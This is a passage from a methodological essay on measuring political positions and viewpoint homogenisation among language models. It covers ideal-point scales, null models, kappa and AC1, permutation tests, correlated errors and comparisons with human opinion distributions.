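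However the models are weighted, the researcher can repeat the analysis leaving out one developer at a time. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) did this with models' descriptions of their own behaviour. The study extracted five dimensions from the models' answers and measured how similar each remained when a developer's models were removed, treating a score of 0.95 or more as equivalent. Most dimensions barely changed, but the score for verbosity fell to 0.611 without OpenAI's four models, so that dimension depended heavily on one company.

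### Ten models that count as fewer than two

Related models tend to give the same answers, so ten of them provide less evidence about models in general than ten unrelated ones would. If *N* respondents' answers each have variance *v*, and any two respondents' answers have a correlation of *r*, the variance of their average is *v*(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)/*N*. The average of *M* independent respondents has a variance of *v*/*M*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent respondents:

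*M* = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) applied this formula to groups of AI forecasting agents. It used a test based on common misconceptions to measure whether agents made mistakes on the same questions. For agents that all ran on Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between their errors was 0.588, so ten of them are equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.588), or 1.59, independent forecasters. For agents that ran on different models, the correlation was 0.396, so ten of them are equivalent to 2.19.

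Adding agents hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*. With a correlation of 0.588, a million agents would be worth 1.70 independent ones. Choosing less closely related respondents helps more. If ten models from ten developers had a correlation of 0.2, they would be worth 3.57. If five of the ten came from each of two developers, with a correlation of 0.8 within each developer and 0.2 between them, the average correlation would be 0.47 and the ten would be worth only 1.92.

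These correlations come from errors on factual questions by small models that are no longer current, so a study of opinions has to estimate its own. Begin and colleagues found that preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour answers that raters prefer, increased the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in one 8-billion-parameter model. Models' opinions could become correlated in the same way if developers train on similar preferences.

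The effective number of respondents describes how precise an average is, which is different from the effective number of viewpoints. It matters when a researcher wants to generalise beyond the models tested. A researcher who only wants to know what these ten chatbots tell people doesn't need it, because they have already tested every chatbot of interest, however closely related the chatbots are.

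Treating repeated runs as separate respondents overstates the evidence even more. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, fitted an item response model to 105 political statements. They followed a rule of thumb that calls for at least five respondents per statement, or 525 in total, so they ran each of their six models 105 times and counted 630 responses. The six were three versions each of just two models: the original, one tuned to be liberal and one tuned to be conservative. The extra runs show how consistently these six answer, but they contain no information about other models. Contreras ran each model 30 times but weighted the runs so that every model counted once. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), a study of 17 models, argues that language models don't meet the assumptions of factor analysis, a related way of finding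 dimensions in answers.

Wachter and colleagues handled refusals more carefully. They first modelled whether a model would answer, then estimated its position from the answers it gave. The untuned ChatGPT declined 92.55% of the time, so its estimated position rests on about eight answers per run. Their conclusion that such models mostly avoid taking sides fairly describes what users would see, but eight answers are weak evidence that the model is balanced when it does take a side.

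### One model, several positions

A legislator casts one recorded vote on a bill, while a model has a distribution of answers that depends on the prompt. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* states that a model has no single ideology to estimate, only "a family of conditional response distributions". The study asked 43 models to answer as a member of Congress, a Supreme Court justice and an ordinary voter and placed them on a separate scale for each role.

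GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models when voting on bills and among the most liberal when answering as a voter, and the reverse was true of Phi 3.5 MoE. A legislator's position can also vary between settings, but such a reversal would be surprising. The two scales come from different questions and different human comparison groups, so their numbers aren't comparable, but the order of the models should have changed less if it reflected a fixed trait.

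The bills and court cases may have been hard to place politically. The study measured how consistently each respondent sided with one party. The typical justice's score corresponds to voting with the usual position of justices appointed by the same party in about 92 cases in 100. The typical model's answers matched one party's justices in about 55 cases in 100 and the other's in 45. The paper suggests that the conservative or liberal direction of a case is rarely obvious from its description. On survey questions, where the direction is clearer, about four in five of the typical model's answers were on the same side. A model's estimated position among voters is therefore more informative than its estimated position among justices.

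A model's answers can also depend on the language of the questions. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), three of five models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the Political Compass when tested in English, Spanish and French, but their exact positions changed.

### Few models and little disagreement

A House of 435 members that holds 500 votes produces 217,500 recorded choices. A program has to estimate 435 positions, 500 slopes and 500 intercepts from these choices, which leaves about 152 choices per unknown. Ten models that each judge 40 propositions produce 400 stances for 90 unknowns, or about 4.4 stances per unknown. Adding propositions barely raises this ratio, because each one adds two unknowns and only ten stances.

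Small legislatures and courts pose the same difficulty. *Small chamber ideal point estimation* and Bailey's *Ideal Point Estimation with a Small Number of Votes* both propose special estimators because the usual ones can fail with so little data. *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data* (Clinton, Jackman and Rivers, 2004) describes its Bayesian method as suitable for a legislature of any size. The method starts from assumptions about the likely positions and updates them with the votes. It will always produce an answer, but with ten models that answer may depend heavily on the starting assumptions, so the researcher should show how the positions change under different ones.

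Near-unanimous answers make this problem worse, as with the second bill above. If all ten models support a proposition, the answers fit any ordering of the models equally well. If nine support it, the answers separate one model from the rest but don't order the other nine. A study can therefore find overwhelming agreement and still publish a neat left-to-right ranking, based on the few propositions that divide the models.

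Even when models disagree a lot, their differences may not fit on a single left-right scale. Here are three invented models and the political side of their answers.

| | Compulsory voting | Wealth tax | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Left | Left | Right |
| Model B | Left | Right | Left |
| Model C | Right | Left | Left |

If the three propositions have equally steep slopes, all three models have the same position, because each gives two left-wing answers and one right-wing answer, but any two of them agree on only one of the three propositions. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, the main dimension explained 32% of the variation in answers to 46 survey questions, so models with the same position on it could still give different mixes of left-wing and right-wing answers. Mistral Large, for example, took liberal positions on healthcare, immigration and abortion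 but a strongly conservative one on policing.

A stronger main dimension may not be political, or even what the researcher meant to measure. Plisiecki and colleagues found a main dimension that explained 47.1% of the variation in scores across questionnaires on subjects such as empathy, values and well-being. It partly reflected how readily models agreed with statements about having feelings and bodily sensations, and partly how socially desirable the statements were. Someone who read only the questionnaires' titles could have mistaken the dimension for a difference in personality.

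The formula also assumes that support rises or falls steadily along the scale, which fails when people at both ends oppose something for opposite reasons. *ℓ0-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation* (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a left-wing Democrat in the US House. A standard method ranked her as more conservative than 69% of House Democrats because she sometimes voted with Republicans in protest against her own party. A model that rejects a wealth tax as too low could likewise end up next to one on the scale that rejects it as theft.

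### Eight models on one axis

The results in *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) show what a single axis can measure and what it can miss, although the paper doesn't estimate ideal points. Khetan and Khetan put eight models through 20 role-play scenarios on topics such as raising the minimum wage. Each scenario had four stages, with growing pressure to take a side. Three judge models scored the responses from 0 to 20 on ten traits, five classed as left-wing and five as right-wing. Khetan and Khetan then rescaled, weighted and added up the trait scores to get a total from −100 (right) to +100 (left).

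The text gives scores between 19 and 39 for seven models and −22.7 for Grok, but the paper's summary of overall scores and its breakdown by trait give different figures.

| Model | Summary of overall scores | Breakdown by trait |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 38.64 | 22.33 |
| DeepSeek | 37.32 | 21.56 |
| GPT | 29.11 | 24.47 |
| Gemini | 28.43 | 14.18 |
| Qwen (instruction-tuned) | 26.10 | 25.24 |
| Qwen (base) | 25.71 | 20.03 |
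| Claude | 24.79 | 27.59 |
| Grok | −7.81 | −17.84 |

The paper doesn't explain the differences, which may come from averaging over different stages. Applying the published weights to Grok's trait scores gives −17.84, so that figure is at least consistent with the breakdown. The summary's −7.81 is not clearly different from zero, because Grok's scores varied so much between scenarios that the 95% confidence interval runs from about −22 to +7.

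Grok is well to the right of the others in both columns, so that finding is fairly secure. The order of the other seven is not secure, because Claude is the least left-wing of them in the first column and the most left-wing in the second.

Zero isn't a neutral score on this scale either. When Khetan and Khetan gave the judges a deliberately balanced response, it scored +15.5 on average. The choice of traits may partly explain this. "Nuanced pragmatism" counts as left-wing and "moral certainty" as right-wing, so a response that carefully weighs both sides scores further left on both traits. These two traits account for about a third of the gap between Claude and Grok in the breakdown, so some of the apparent political difference is a difference in how firmly the models state their views.

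The paper also summarises the models' stances on five of the topics. Claude and GPT are less than five points apart in both columns, but GPT supported a $25 minimum wage and a halfway house in the neighbourhood, while Claude and Grok opposed both. Claude took the same side as Grok on four of the five topics and the same side as GPT on only three, even counting GPT's "mixed / oppose" on teaching gender theory as opposition. Five topics are too few to establish which models are most alike, but they show that models with similar scores can take different stances.

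### What a scale is good for

A scale is still useful for summarising more answers than anyone could read, and the problem of which models to include largely disappears if people or parties define the scale. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, had models vote on 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish parliamentary motions. Experts had already placed most of the parties on two scales, one for economic policy and one for social and cultural issues. The researchers worked out how to predict those placements from the parties' votes, then applied the same calculation to the models' votes, so adding five versions of one model would not move any other model or party.

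The predictions worked well for the parties, accounting for between 81% and 97% of the variation when the researchers left out each party in turn and predicted its placement from the others. In all three countries, the models clustered tightly, away from the right-wing conservative parties.

The Dutch results also show why a second axis is useful. On economic policy, the models scored about 4 to 6, in the same range as progressive parties such as GroenLinks-PvdA and Volt. On social and cultural issues, the models scored about 5 to 6, closer to the Christian Democrats than to those progressive parties, which scored about 1 to 2. Someone who saw only the economic scale would have matched the models with the wrong parties.

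Even a scale based on parties doesn't guarantee that the models' answers reflect political differences. In Spain, the models lay almost on a diagonal line, which could also happen if some models vote "for" more often than others, whatever the motion. The models were also fairly old, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, so the results may not apply to current models.

Scales are also good at detecting a shift that many models share. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* compared three models before and after instruction tuning, using a scale on which strong Democrats averaged −3.06 in the 2022 survey. Before tuning, two were near the centre and the third, Llama 3.1 70B, was at −1.73. Afterwards all three were close to −2.75. A network of agreement would have shown that the tuned models were more alike, but not that they had moved in the same direction.

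Even when a cluster of models is real, it is doubtful that such a scale can rank the models within it. *Estimating Consensus Ideal Points Using Multi-Source Data* (Meisels, Huang and Tang, 2026) reports a similar problem with American politicians. Ideal points estimated from votes, donations and campaign websites all separate Democrats from Republicans, but the rankings they give within a party correlate only weakly. Most language models are about as close together as members of one party, so small differences between their scores deserve little weight unless the differences recur with other propositions and prompts.

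## Testing whether models agree more than chance predicts

Models can have similar positions on a political scale without agreeing more often than chance predicts. GPT-5 and Gemini, for example, had to agree on most UN resolutions because each supported nearly all of them. To test for homogenisation, a researcher needs a null model, an estimate of how often models would agree if they answered independently. But "independently" has several reasonable meanings, and the result can depend on which one the researcher chooses.

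### Correcting for each model's habits

Suppose two models judge 50 contested propositions. Each supports 40, and they give the same answer to 44.

| | Model B for | Model B against | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A for | 37 | 3 | 40 |
| Model A against | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Total | 40 | 10 | 50 |

The models agree on 88% of the propositions. If each supported a random 80% of them, both would support 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and both would oppose 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so chance predicts 68% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* describes as the most commonly used measure of agreement between two raters, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

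κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.88 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.63

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means as much agreement as chance predicts.

If each model answers every proposition many times, comparing only their most common answers can mislead. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, give an example with two options. One pair of models gives the first option probabilities of 49% and 51%, so their most likely answers differ. Another pair gives it 99% and 51%, so their most likely answers match. But if one answer were drawn at random from each model, the answers would match 50% of the time for the first pair and 51% for the second. Goel and colleagues therefore calculate observed agreement from the probabilities, which gives the chance that two answers match when one is drawn from each model, as in an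 agreement network.

Kappa also depends on whether each proposition is worded as a claim or as its negation. Suppose each model supports 20 of the 25 propositions in each half of the set, and the researcher then replaces the propositions in one half with their negations. If neither model tends to agree with statements regardless of their content, each now answers "for" on 25 of the 50. They still agree on 88%, but the agreement expected by chance is now only 50%, so kappa rises to 0.76 although neither model has changed its position.

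Kappa can be negative for models that almost always agree. If two models each support 48 of 50 propositions and disagree on four, they agree on 92%, but chance predicts 92.3%, so kappa is −0.04. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* explains that it affects all measures of this kind. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* found that an alternative called AC1 was less sensitive to lopsided answers. For two options, chance agreement under AC1 is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average share of "for" answers. In this example, chance agreement is 7.7% and AC1 is 0.91.

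Choosing between kappa and AC1 partly means deciding what counts as homogenisation. Kappa treats agreement that results from a shared tendency to say "for" as chance, while AC1 counts most of it as real. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* recommends also reporting agreement separately for each category. In the 50-proposition example, 92.5% of the "for" answers match the other model's answer, compared with 70% of the "against" answers. If each model instead gives 48 "for" answers, none of the "against" answers match. These figures and the raw agreement are easier to interpret than kappa alone.

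### The 35 propositions that every model supports

Suppose the two models belong to a larger group in which every model supports the same 35 propositions. On the other 15, models A and B each support five and give the same answer on nine. By chance, they would be expected to agree on 15 × (1/9 + 4/9) = 8.3, so kappa on these 15 is only 0.10.

Two null models give different predictions for the same answers. The first gives each language model a fixed rate of support and predicts 34 agreements. The second also allows for differences between propositions and predicts 35 + 8.3 = 43.3, almost exactly the 44 observed. Someone using the second could report that the language models show hardly any excess agreement.

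Whether a null model should treat agreement on the 35 propositions as expected depends on why the language models agree on them. Agreement on some Political Compass Test items would need no further explanation, because almost anyone would support them. But the researcher chose the 35 because informed people disagree about them. If that choice was sound, the content of the propositions can't fully explain the unanimity, and a null model that treats it as expected includes the homogenisation in its baseline.

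The models' answers alone can't show whether agreement comes from the proposition or from the models, because a one-sided proposition and a one-sided group of models produce the same table of answers. Evidence from outside the group, such as people's judgements, can help. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) found that models largely agree with one another about which parts of a text matter, but that their judgements match people's only weakly. If the text made the answer obvious, people's judgements should have matched the models' more closely.

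The main result should include the 35, just as an agreement network should include unanimous propositions. The other 15 show only whether models A and B are more alike than we would expect of two members of this group.

Dropping unanimous propositions also introduces a bias, because the remaining propositions are ones on which at least one model disagreed. Suppose three independent models each support a random 80% of propositions. If the researcher drops every proposition that all three support, the average kappa between two of the models on the rest will be about −0.36. With ten models, it will be about −0.03. Dropping unanimous answers can therefore make a small group of unrelated models appear to disagree more than chance predicts.

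### Models that make the same mistakes

Much of the research on excess agreement uses questions with right answers, where two accurate models often agree because both are right. As Goel and colleagues point out, two independent models with 90% accuracy will agree on at least 81% of questions.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by counting how often two models chose the same wrong answer, using only questions that both got wrong. They used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, Stanford's HELM and one run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable models. (A different team wrote *Argument Collapse*.)

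| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer, if chosen at random | 33.3% | 12.7% |
| Same wrong answer, observed average | 60% | 42.3% |
| Pairs above the random rate | 97.5% | 100% |

Two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, by 2.2 percentage points on HELM and 6.6 on Hugging Face, after allowing for the other factors in the analysis. Accuracy mattered more on HELM, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average gave the same wrong answer about 13.5 points more often. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

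The null model in this study treats every wrong answer as equally likely to be chosen, which isn't true of real questions. If one of three wrong options attracts 75% of the errors and the other two attract 12.5% each, two independent models that both answer wrongly will choose the same option 59% of the time, close to the 60% observed on HELM. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to being right and that some questions are harder than others. Shared training could also make models favor the same wrong option, so uneven options don't rule out a connection between the models.

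A similar problem affects *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), which had three older models forecast the outcomes of 568 yes-or-no questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concluded that the models amount to "a single oracle with noise". But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and every forecaster faces the same outcome, so errors can be correlated even when the forecasts are unrelated. For example, if 30% of events happen and two forecasters choose probabilities at random with a standard deviation of 0.2, the outcomes have a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 and the forecasts 0.2² = 0.04, so the errors have a correlation of 0.21/(0.21 + 0.04) = 0.84. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but that range comes from other work, not from people answering these 568 questions.

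### Adding difficulty to the null model

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) tested how much of the agreement comes from some questions being harder than others. The paper uses "monoculture" to mean models agreeing too much. Its data came from the same two leaderboards, with 72 models on HELM and 451 on Hugging Face.

Jo and colleagues used an item response model as their null model. This kind of model is also used to place legislators on a political scale, but here the scale measures a language model's ability. The fitted model gives each language model a probability of answering each question correctly. The researchers subtracted that probability from the actual result, scored 1 for right and 0 for wrong, to get a residual. A language model with a 90% chance of success that gets a question wrong has a residual of −0.9. The correlation between two language models'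 residuals measures their excess agreement, and it is positive when they tend to succeed and fail together more often than the null model predicts. To distinguish between different wrong answers, the researchers treated every answer option as a separate item, which gave 56,168 items for HELM.

One comparison used four null models. Two came from Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues, a third allowed only for ability, and the fourth allowed for both ability and difficulty. Excess agreement was widespread under the first three, which ignored difficulty. With difficulty included, the correlations shrank substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. The results were similar when each question counted as a single item.

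On its own, this experiment suggests that models are much less alike than earlier studies found, but its difficulty estimates come from the models' own results. A question that every model gets wrong will be rated as hard even if the models all learned the same mistake.

### Adding more varied models

In a second experiment, Jo and colleagues began with only the OpenAI models on HELM, which probably have a lot in common, and adjusted for difficulty as before. The remaining correlations looked like noise. They then added other companies' models in stages and repeated the calculation each time. The OpenAI models now appeared more closely correlated, although their answers had not changed.

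When the data included only OpenAI models, the program could account for a shared failure by rating the question as extremely hard. That rating no longer fit the data once other models answered the question correctly. Similarly, if the researcher added several models that opposed 20 of the 35 propositions, those 20 would stop looking one-sided, and the original group's agreement on them would need another explanation.

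The researchers repeated the experiment with 57 simpler programs that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Forty were random forests, which all work by combining many decision trees. The forests seemed unrelated when analyzed alone, but correlations between the forests appeared as the researchers added two other types of program, and finally 25 artificial ones whose chance of success did not depend on the question.

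Adding more varied models doesn't necessarily make the estimate more accurate. Artificial programs for which every question is equally hard make real differences in difficulty harder to see, so some ordinary agreement may look excessive. A model that answers at random would make almost any group look homogenised. For a study of viewpoints, the added models should be ones that people could plausibly consult, from developers with different data and methods.

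### Why no null model can settle the matter

Jo and colleagues prove that for any pattern of agreement, some null model predicts it. One such null model gives each language model its own probability of supporting each proposition, set to 100% where the language model said "for" and 0% where it said "against". The answers then count as independent because none is left to chance, and the null model predicts all 44 agreements in the example without explaining why they occur.

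Less extreme null models have the same problem to a smaller degree. Adding a feature never worsens the best possible fit, and the unexplained correlations approach zero as the null model becomes flexible enough to reproduce the data. Jo and colleagues saw this when they let language models differ in up to 64 kinds of ability instead of one. A test may therefore show no excess agreement only because the null model was too flexible.

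They also prove that if the models or the questions are too similar, very different combinations of ability and difficulty fit the answers almost equally well. The estimated excess then depends on which combination the program returns. More variety narrows the range of combinations that fit. The test is therefore least reliable for the most homogeneous groups, which researchers most want to detect.

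Jo and colleagues recommend three steps:

1. Choose a varied set of models and questions and several reasonable null models, and justify each choice. The null models should come from a theory about which kinds of agreement to expect, not from whichever fits best.
2. Compare the results under all the null models. If they agree, the conclusion is defensible.
3. If the results differ, look for an interpretable reason.

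Jo and colleagues followed the third step by letting models differ in two kinds of ability. On HELM, the models still lay almost along a single line that matched their overall accuracy. The researchers could not tell whether ability and difficulty were enough to explain the results or the models were too similar to reveal anything else. On Hugging Face, the models formed two clusters that tended to match the models' developers and families, but not accuracy or subject. The researchers concluded that this second dimension should not be explained away and that some monoculture exists there.

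That conclusion assumes that a shared origin is part of the problem, not a harmless explanation for it. This seems right for contested questions, because a user who gets the same argument from every model is no better off for knowing that the models share a developer.

### Replacing difficulty with one-sidedness

Propositions on contested questions differ in how one-sided the answers are, though not in difficulty, because they have no right answers. If a share *p* of respondents support a proposition, two independent respondents will take the same stance with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². This is 50% for an even split, 82% for a 90–10 split and 100% for unanimity. Unlike the chance agreement in kappa, this probability stays the same if the researcher negates the proposition and respondents reverse their answers.

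The result depends heavily on the source of *p*. The outside estimates in the table below assume that 80% of informed people support each of the 35 propositions and a third support each of the other 15.

| What the null model allows for | Agreements expected out of 50 | Kappa against this expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Each model's overall rate of support | 34.0 | 0.63 |
| One-sidedness, estimated from the models | 43.3 | 0.10 |
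| One-sidedness, estimated from outside | 32.1 | 0.66 |
| Every individual answer | 44.0 | 0.00 |

A researcher who estimates each proposition's one-sidedness from the models being tested can't use that estimate to test whether the group as a whole agrees more than chance predicts. The number of agreeing pairs on a proposition depends only on how many models took each side. If eight of ten models support it, 28 pairs agree in support and one pair agrees in opposition. A null model that reproduces every split therefore reproduces the group's average agreement. A researcher can use it to find pairs that agree more than others, but not to show that all the pairs agree too much.

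### What each shuffle keeps fixed

A permutation test applies the same ideas without a formula for the probabilities. The researcher shuffles the answers many times in a way that breaks one kind of connection, recalculates the agreement each time, and counts how often the shuffled agreement is at least as high as the agreement in the real data. There are three natural ways to shuffle.

| What the researcher shuffles | What stays fixed | What the test can detect |
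|---|---|---|
| Each model's answers, across propositions | How often each model says "for" | Models supporting the same propositions |
| The answers to each proposition, across models | How one-sided each proposition is | Some pairs being closer than others |
| Answers in matched swaps | Both of these | Some pairs being closer than both habits and one-sidedness predict |

In the example, the first kind of shuffle gives an average of 34 agreements, and only about one shuffle in 8,400 gives 44 or more, so the two models clearly tend to support the same propositions. If the researcher shuffles only the 15 propositions that divide the group, 57% of shuffles give at least the nine agreements observed, so this test gives no evidence of a special connection between the two models.

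The second kind of shuffle leaves the group's average agreement unchanged, as explained above. It can test whether models from the same developer are unusually close, or whether the groups in an agreement network are clearer than chance would produce. But it doesn't preserve each model's rate of support. If two models answer "for" to every question and the rest are more selective, those two will look connected even if they share only that tendency.

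Matched swaps solve that problem. Suppose model A supports a wealth tax and opposes voting at 16, while model B does the reverse. If we swap their answers to both propositions, each model still has one "for" and one "against", and each proposition still has the same split. After thousands of such swaps among all the models, the table has the same totals but a different arrangement of answers.

The researcher should shuffle linked answers together. If a model answered a proposition fifty times, all fifty answers should move together. Otherwise, the shuffled models will look less consistent than the real ones. In the first kind of shuffle, a proposition and its negation should also move as a pair, as they do when the researcher resamples propositions to check a network's groups.

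Jo and colleagues say it remains unclear what null model would suit free text. Researchers can avoid part of this difficulty by first sorting answers into viewpoints, because they can then shuffle the viewpoint labels instead of modelling sentences. But any sorting errors carry over into the test.

### Positions that no model takes

A test based on pairs can miss whether any model offers a different answer, which matters to users. Kim and colleagues studied the equivalent problem in hiring by simulating employers that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.75^20, or 0.3%. But random ranking ignores the quality of the applications, and some applicants may have been a poor fit for the job.

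Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, studied 50 models on six prediction tasks with four versions of the prompt. They found that the models were similar, but that it was rare for all of them to exclude the same person, and that changing the prompt produced some variety even within a single model. They place the models between two extremes, one where all models behave identically and one where outcomes vary excessively with the choice of model. Their tasks did not measure viewpoints, but the distinction between similarity and unanimity also applies to viewpoints, since a group of models can agree far more than chance predicts and still include one that argues the other side.

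A researcher can apply this to contested questions by counting the propositions on which every model takes the same stance and comparing that count with the number expected by chance. If ten models each supported a random 80% of the 50 propositions, all ten would support about 5.4 of them. If ten real models with that rate of support all supported 35, that would be far too many for the rate alone to explain. With three models, chance alone would produce 25.6, so 35 would be much less surprising.

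### Few models and many pairs

A kappa calculated from 50 propositions is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the kappa of 0.63 runs from roughly 0.34 to 0.91. For the kappa of 0.10 from 15 propositions, it runs from about −0.46 to 0.66, which is compatible with both independence and strong agreement. A study that finds no significant excess agreement should report the interval, or readers may mistake a lack of data for evidence of diversity.

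Adding propositions makes the estimate for these two models more precise, but it doesn't show how other models would behave. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) compared six models that judged Korean support dialogues. Average kappa was only 0.005 higher for models from the same provider than for models from different providers, with an interval from −0.001 to 0.012. That interval comes from resampling the items, so it describes how the gap might change with other dialogues. It doesn't describe how the gap might change with other models, and all 15 pairs come from the same six. For shared errors, however, models from the same company did agree more, so it would be unwise to assume a developer effect of any particular size for political questions.

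With few models, some permutation tests can't reach the usual 5% significance threshold. Suppose two developers have three models each, and a researcher tests for a developer effect by shuffling the developers' names among the models. Six models can form two groups of three in only ten ways, so even if the real grouping gives the clearest separation, the probability of doing that well by chance is one in ten. With four models from each developer, there are 35 possible groupings, and the lowest possible probability is about 3%.

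Testing every pair of models risks mistaking luck for real agreement. Twelve models form 66 pairs, so if all the models were independent, about three pairs would pass a 5% test by luck. The Holm correction guards against this. The researcher sorts the pairs by their p-values, where a p-value is the chance of seeing at least that much agreement under the null model. The smallest p-value must be no more than 0.05/66, or 0.00076, the next no more than 0.05/65, and so on until one fails. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* used this correction when it compared the similarity of each model's answers with that of people's answers in each language. The models' answers were significantly more alike than people's in 271 of 299 combinations of model and language.

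The running example has a p-value of about 0.00012, which would pass this test among 12 models. Among 30 models, which form 435 pairs, it would narrowly miss the threshold for the smallest p-value. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, so no pair among 12 models could pass, however closely the two agreed. About 10,000 shuffles would be enough.

The pairs also overlap, since each of the 12 models appears in 11 of them, so a standard error that treats all 66 as independent observations will usually be too small. One solution is to record the highest agreement between any two models in each shuffle, then compare every real pair with those maximums. This accounts for both the number of pairs and their overlap. A simpler solution is to choose one main test before collecting the answers, such as whether the group's average agreement exceeds the level predicted by outside estimates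 of one-sidedness, and to treat the individual pairs as leads for a later study.

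## Comparing the range with the views people hold

A null model and a count of viewpoints both need outside evidence of how one-sided each proposition is, and the obvious source is people. An effective number of 1.5 is too low if people's answers to the same question score 4, but about right if 80% of people hold one view and the rest divide evenly between two others. The count also can't show whether the models express the views that people hold.

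### Choosing the people

"Too narrow" means something different for each group of people a researcher might choose.

| Comparison group | The models are too narrow if they... | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A national sample | give some answers much less often than the country's people do | Survey options usually leave out reasons |
| Samples from several countries | miss views that are common elsewhere | The result depends on how much each country counts |
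| Experts | miss positions that specialists still defend | Experts may not share the public's values |
| Political parties | miss positions with organised support | Parties ignore some views that many voters hold |
| People answering the same prompts in free text | express fewer viewpoints than an equal number of people | Some of the answers may come from chatbots |

A pool of answers can look complete or narrow depending on which source of views it is compared with. If 40% of voters want compulsory voting but no party proposes it, a pool with no answers in favour looks complete when compared with the party programmes, even though it omits a view that a survey of voters would show is common.

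When results from several countries are combined, the weight given to each country can decide which side has the majority. Suppose 60% of people support compulsory voting in a country of 300 million, and 20% do in a country of 10 million. Overall support is 59% if every person counts equally and 40% if every country does. Wu and Bodhwani add that a model's predictions can be close to the actual figure for each country and still understate the differences between countries. If support is 60% in one country and 40% in another, a model that predicts 55% and 45% is off by only five points in each but halves the gap between them.

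Fifty runs of one model are a single source, so comparing them with fifty people has the same limitation as the earlier comparison with web pages. To find out whether models as a group express a narrower range of views than people do, the researcher should collect answers from many models.

### Three aims that need different measures

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model can be pluralistic. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. A steerable model answers faithfully from a specified perspective, such as that of a philosophy or a social group. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

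Coverage, the share of people's viewpoints that the model includes, is the natural measure for the first aim. Wu and Bodhwani pair it with validity, the share of the model's viewpoints that people hold. Suppose people hold five views, and a model lists ten, including four of those five. Its coverage is 80%, but its validity is 40%. Without validity, a model could improve its result by inventing positions.

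A common measure for the third aim is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's shares and people's shares. It equals the smallest share of the model's answers that would have to change for the two to match. Suppose 55% of people support compulsory voting and 45% oppose it. Here are four invented models.

| Model's answers | Effective number (order 2) | Distance from people | Most common stance matches people's | Views in each answer |
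|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always for | 1 | 0.45 | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| 45% for, 55% against | 1.98 | 0.10 | No | 1 of 2 |
| 55% for, 45% against | 1.98 | 0 | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| Always sets out both sides | 1 | 1 | No | 2 of 2 |

The model with the reversed majority has the same effective number as people's own answers, 1.98, so a researcher who compared only effective numbers would give it a perfect score. It also scores well on distance, and much better than the model that always says "for". The model that always says "for" does better on a test of whether a model's most common stance matches people's. The model that always sets out both sides gets the worst possible distance, because all its answers are neutral and nobody in this population is, yet it is the only one that shows every reader both views.

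None of these columns measures steerability, because measuring it requires asking the model to take a particular perspective. Wu and Bodhwani suggest checking whether this instruction brings the model's answers closer to those of real people with that perspective. Suppose a model's answers on compulsory voting are evenly split without such an instruction, and the researcher asks it to answer as a member of a group in which 60% support compulsory voting. If the model then says "for" every time, it has moved in the right direction but exaggerated the group's support, and its distance from the group has grown from 0.10 to 0.40.

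The distance can also be small when a model omits a view entirely. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 70% of people choose one answer, 20% a second and 10% a third, while a model gives these answers 70%, 30% and 0% of the time. The distance is only 0.10, even though the model never gives the third answer. A study should therefore report the omitted views as well as the distance.

The shares of people who hold each view are estimates too. With 1,000 respondents, a 55% majority has a margin of error of about three points, so the majority is probably real. With 100 respondents, the margin is about ten points, which is too large to say with confidence which side is ahead.

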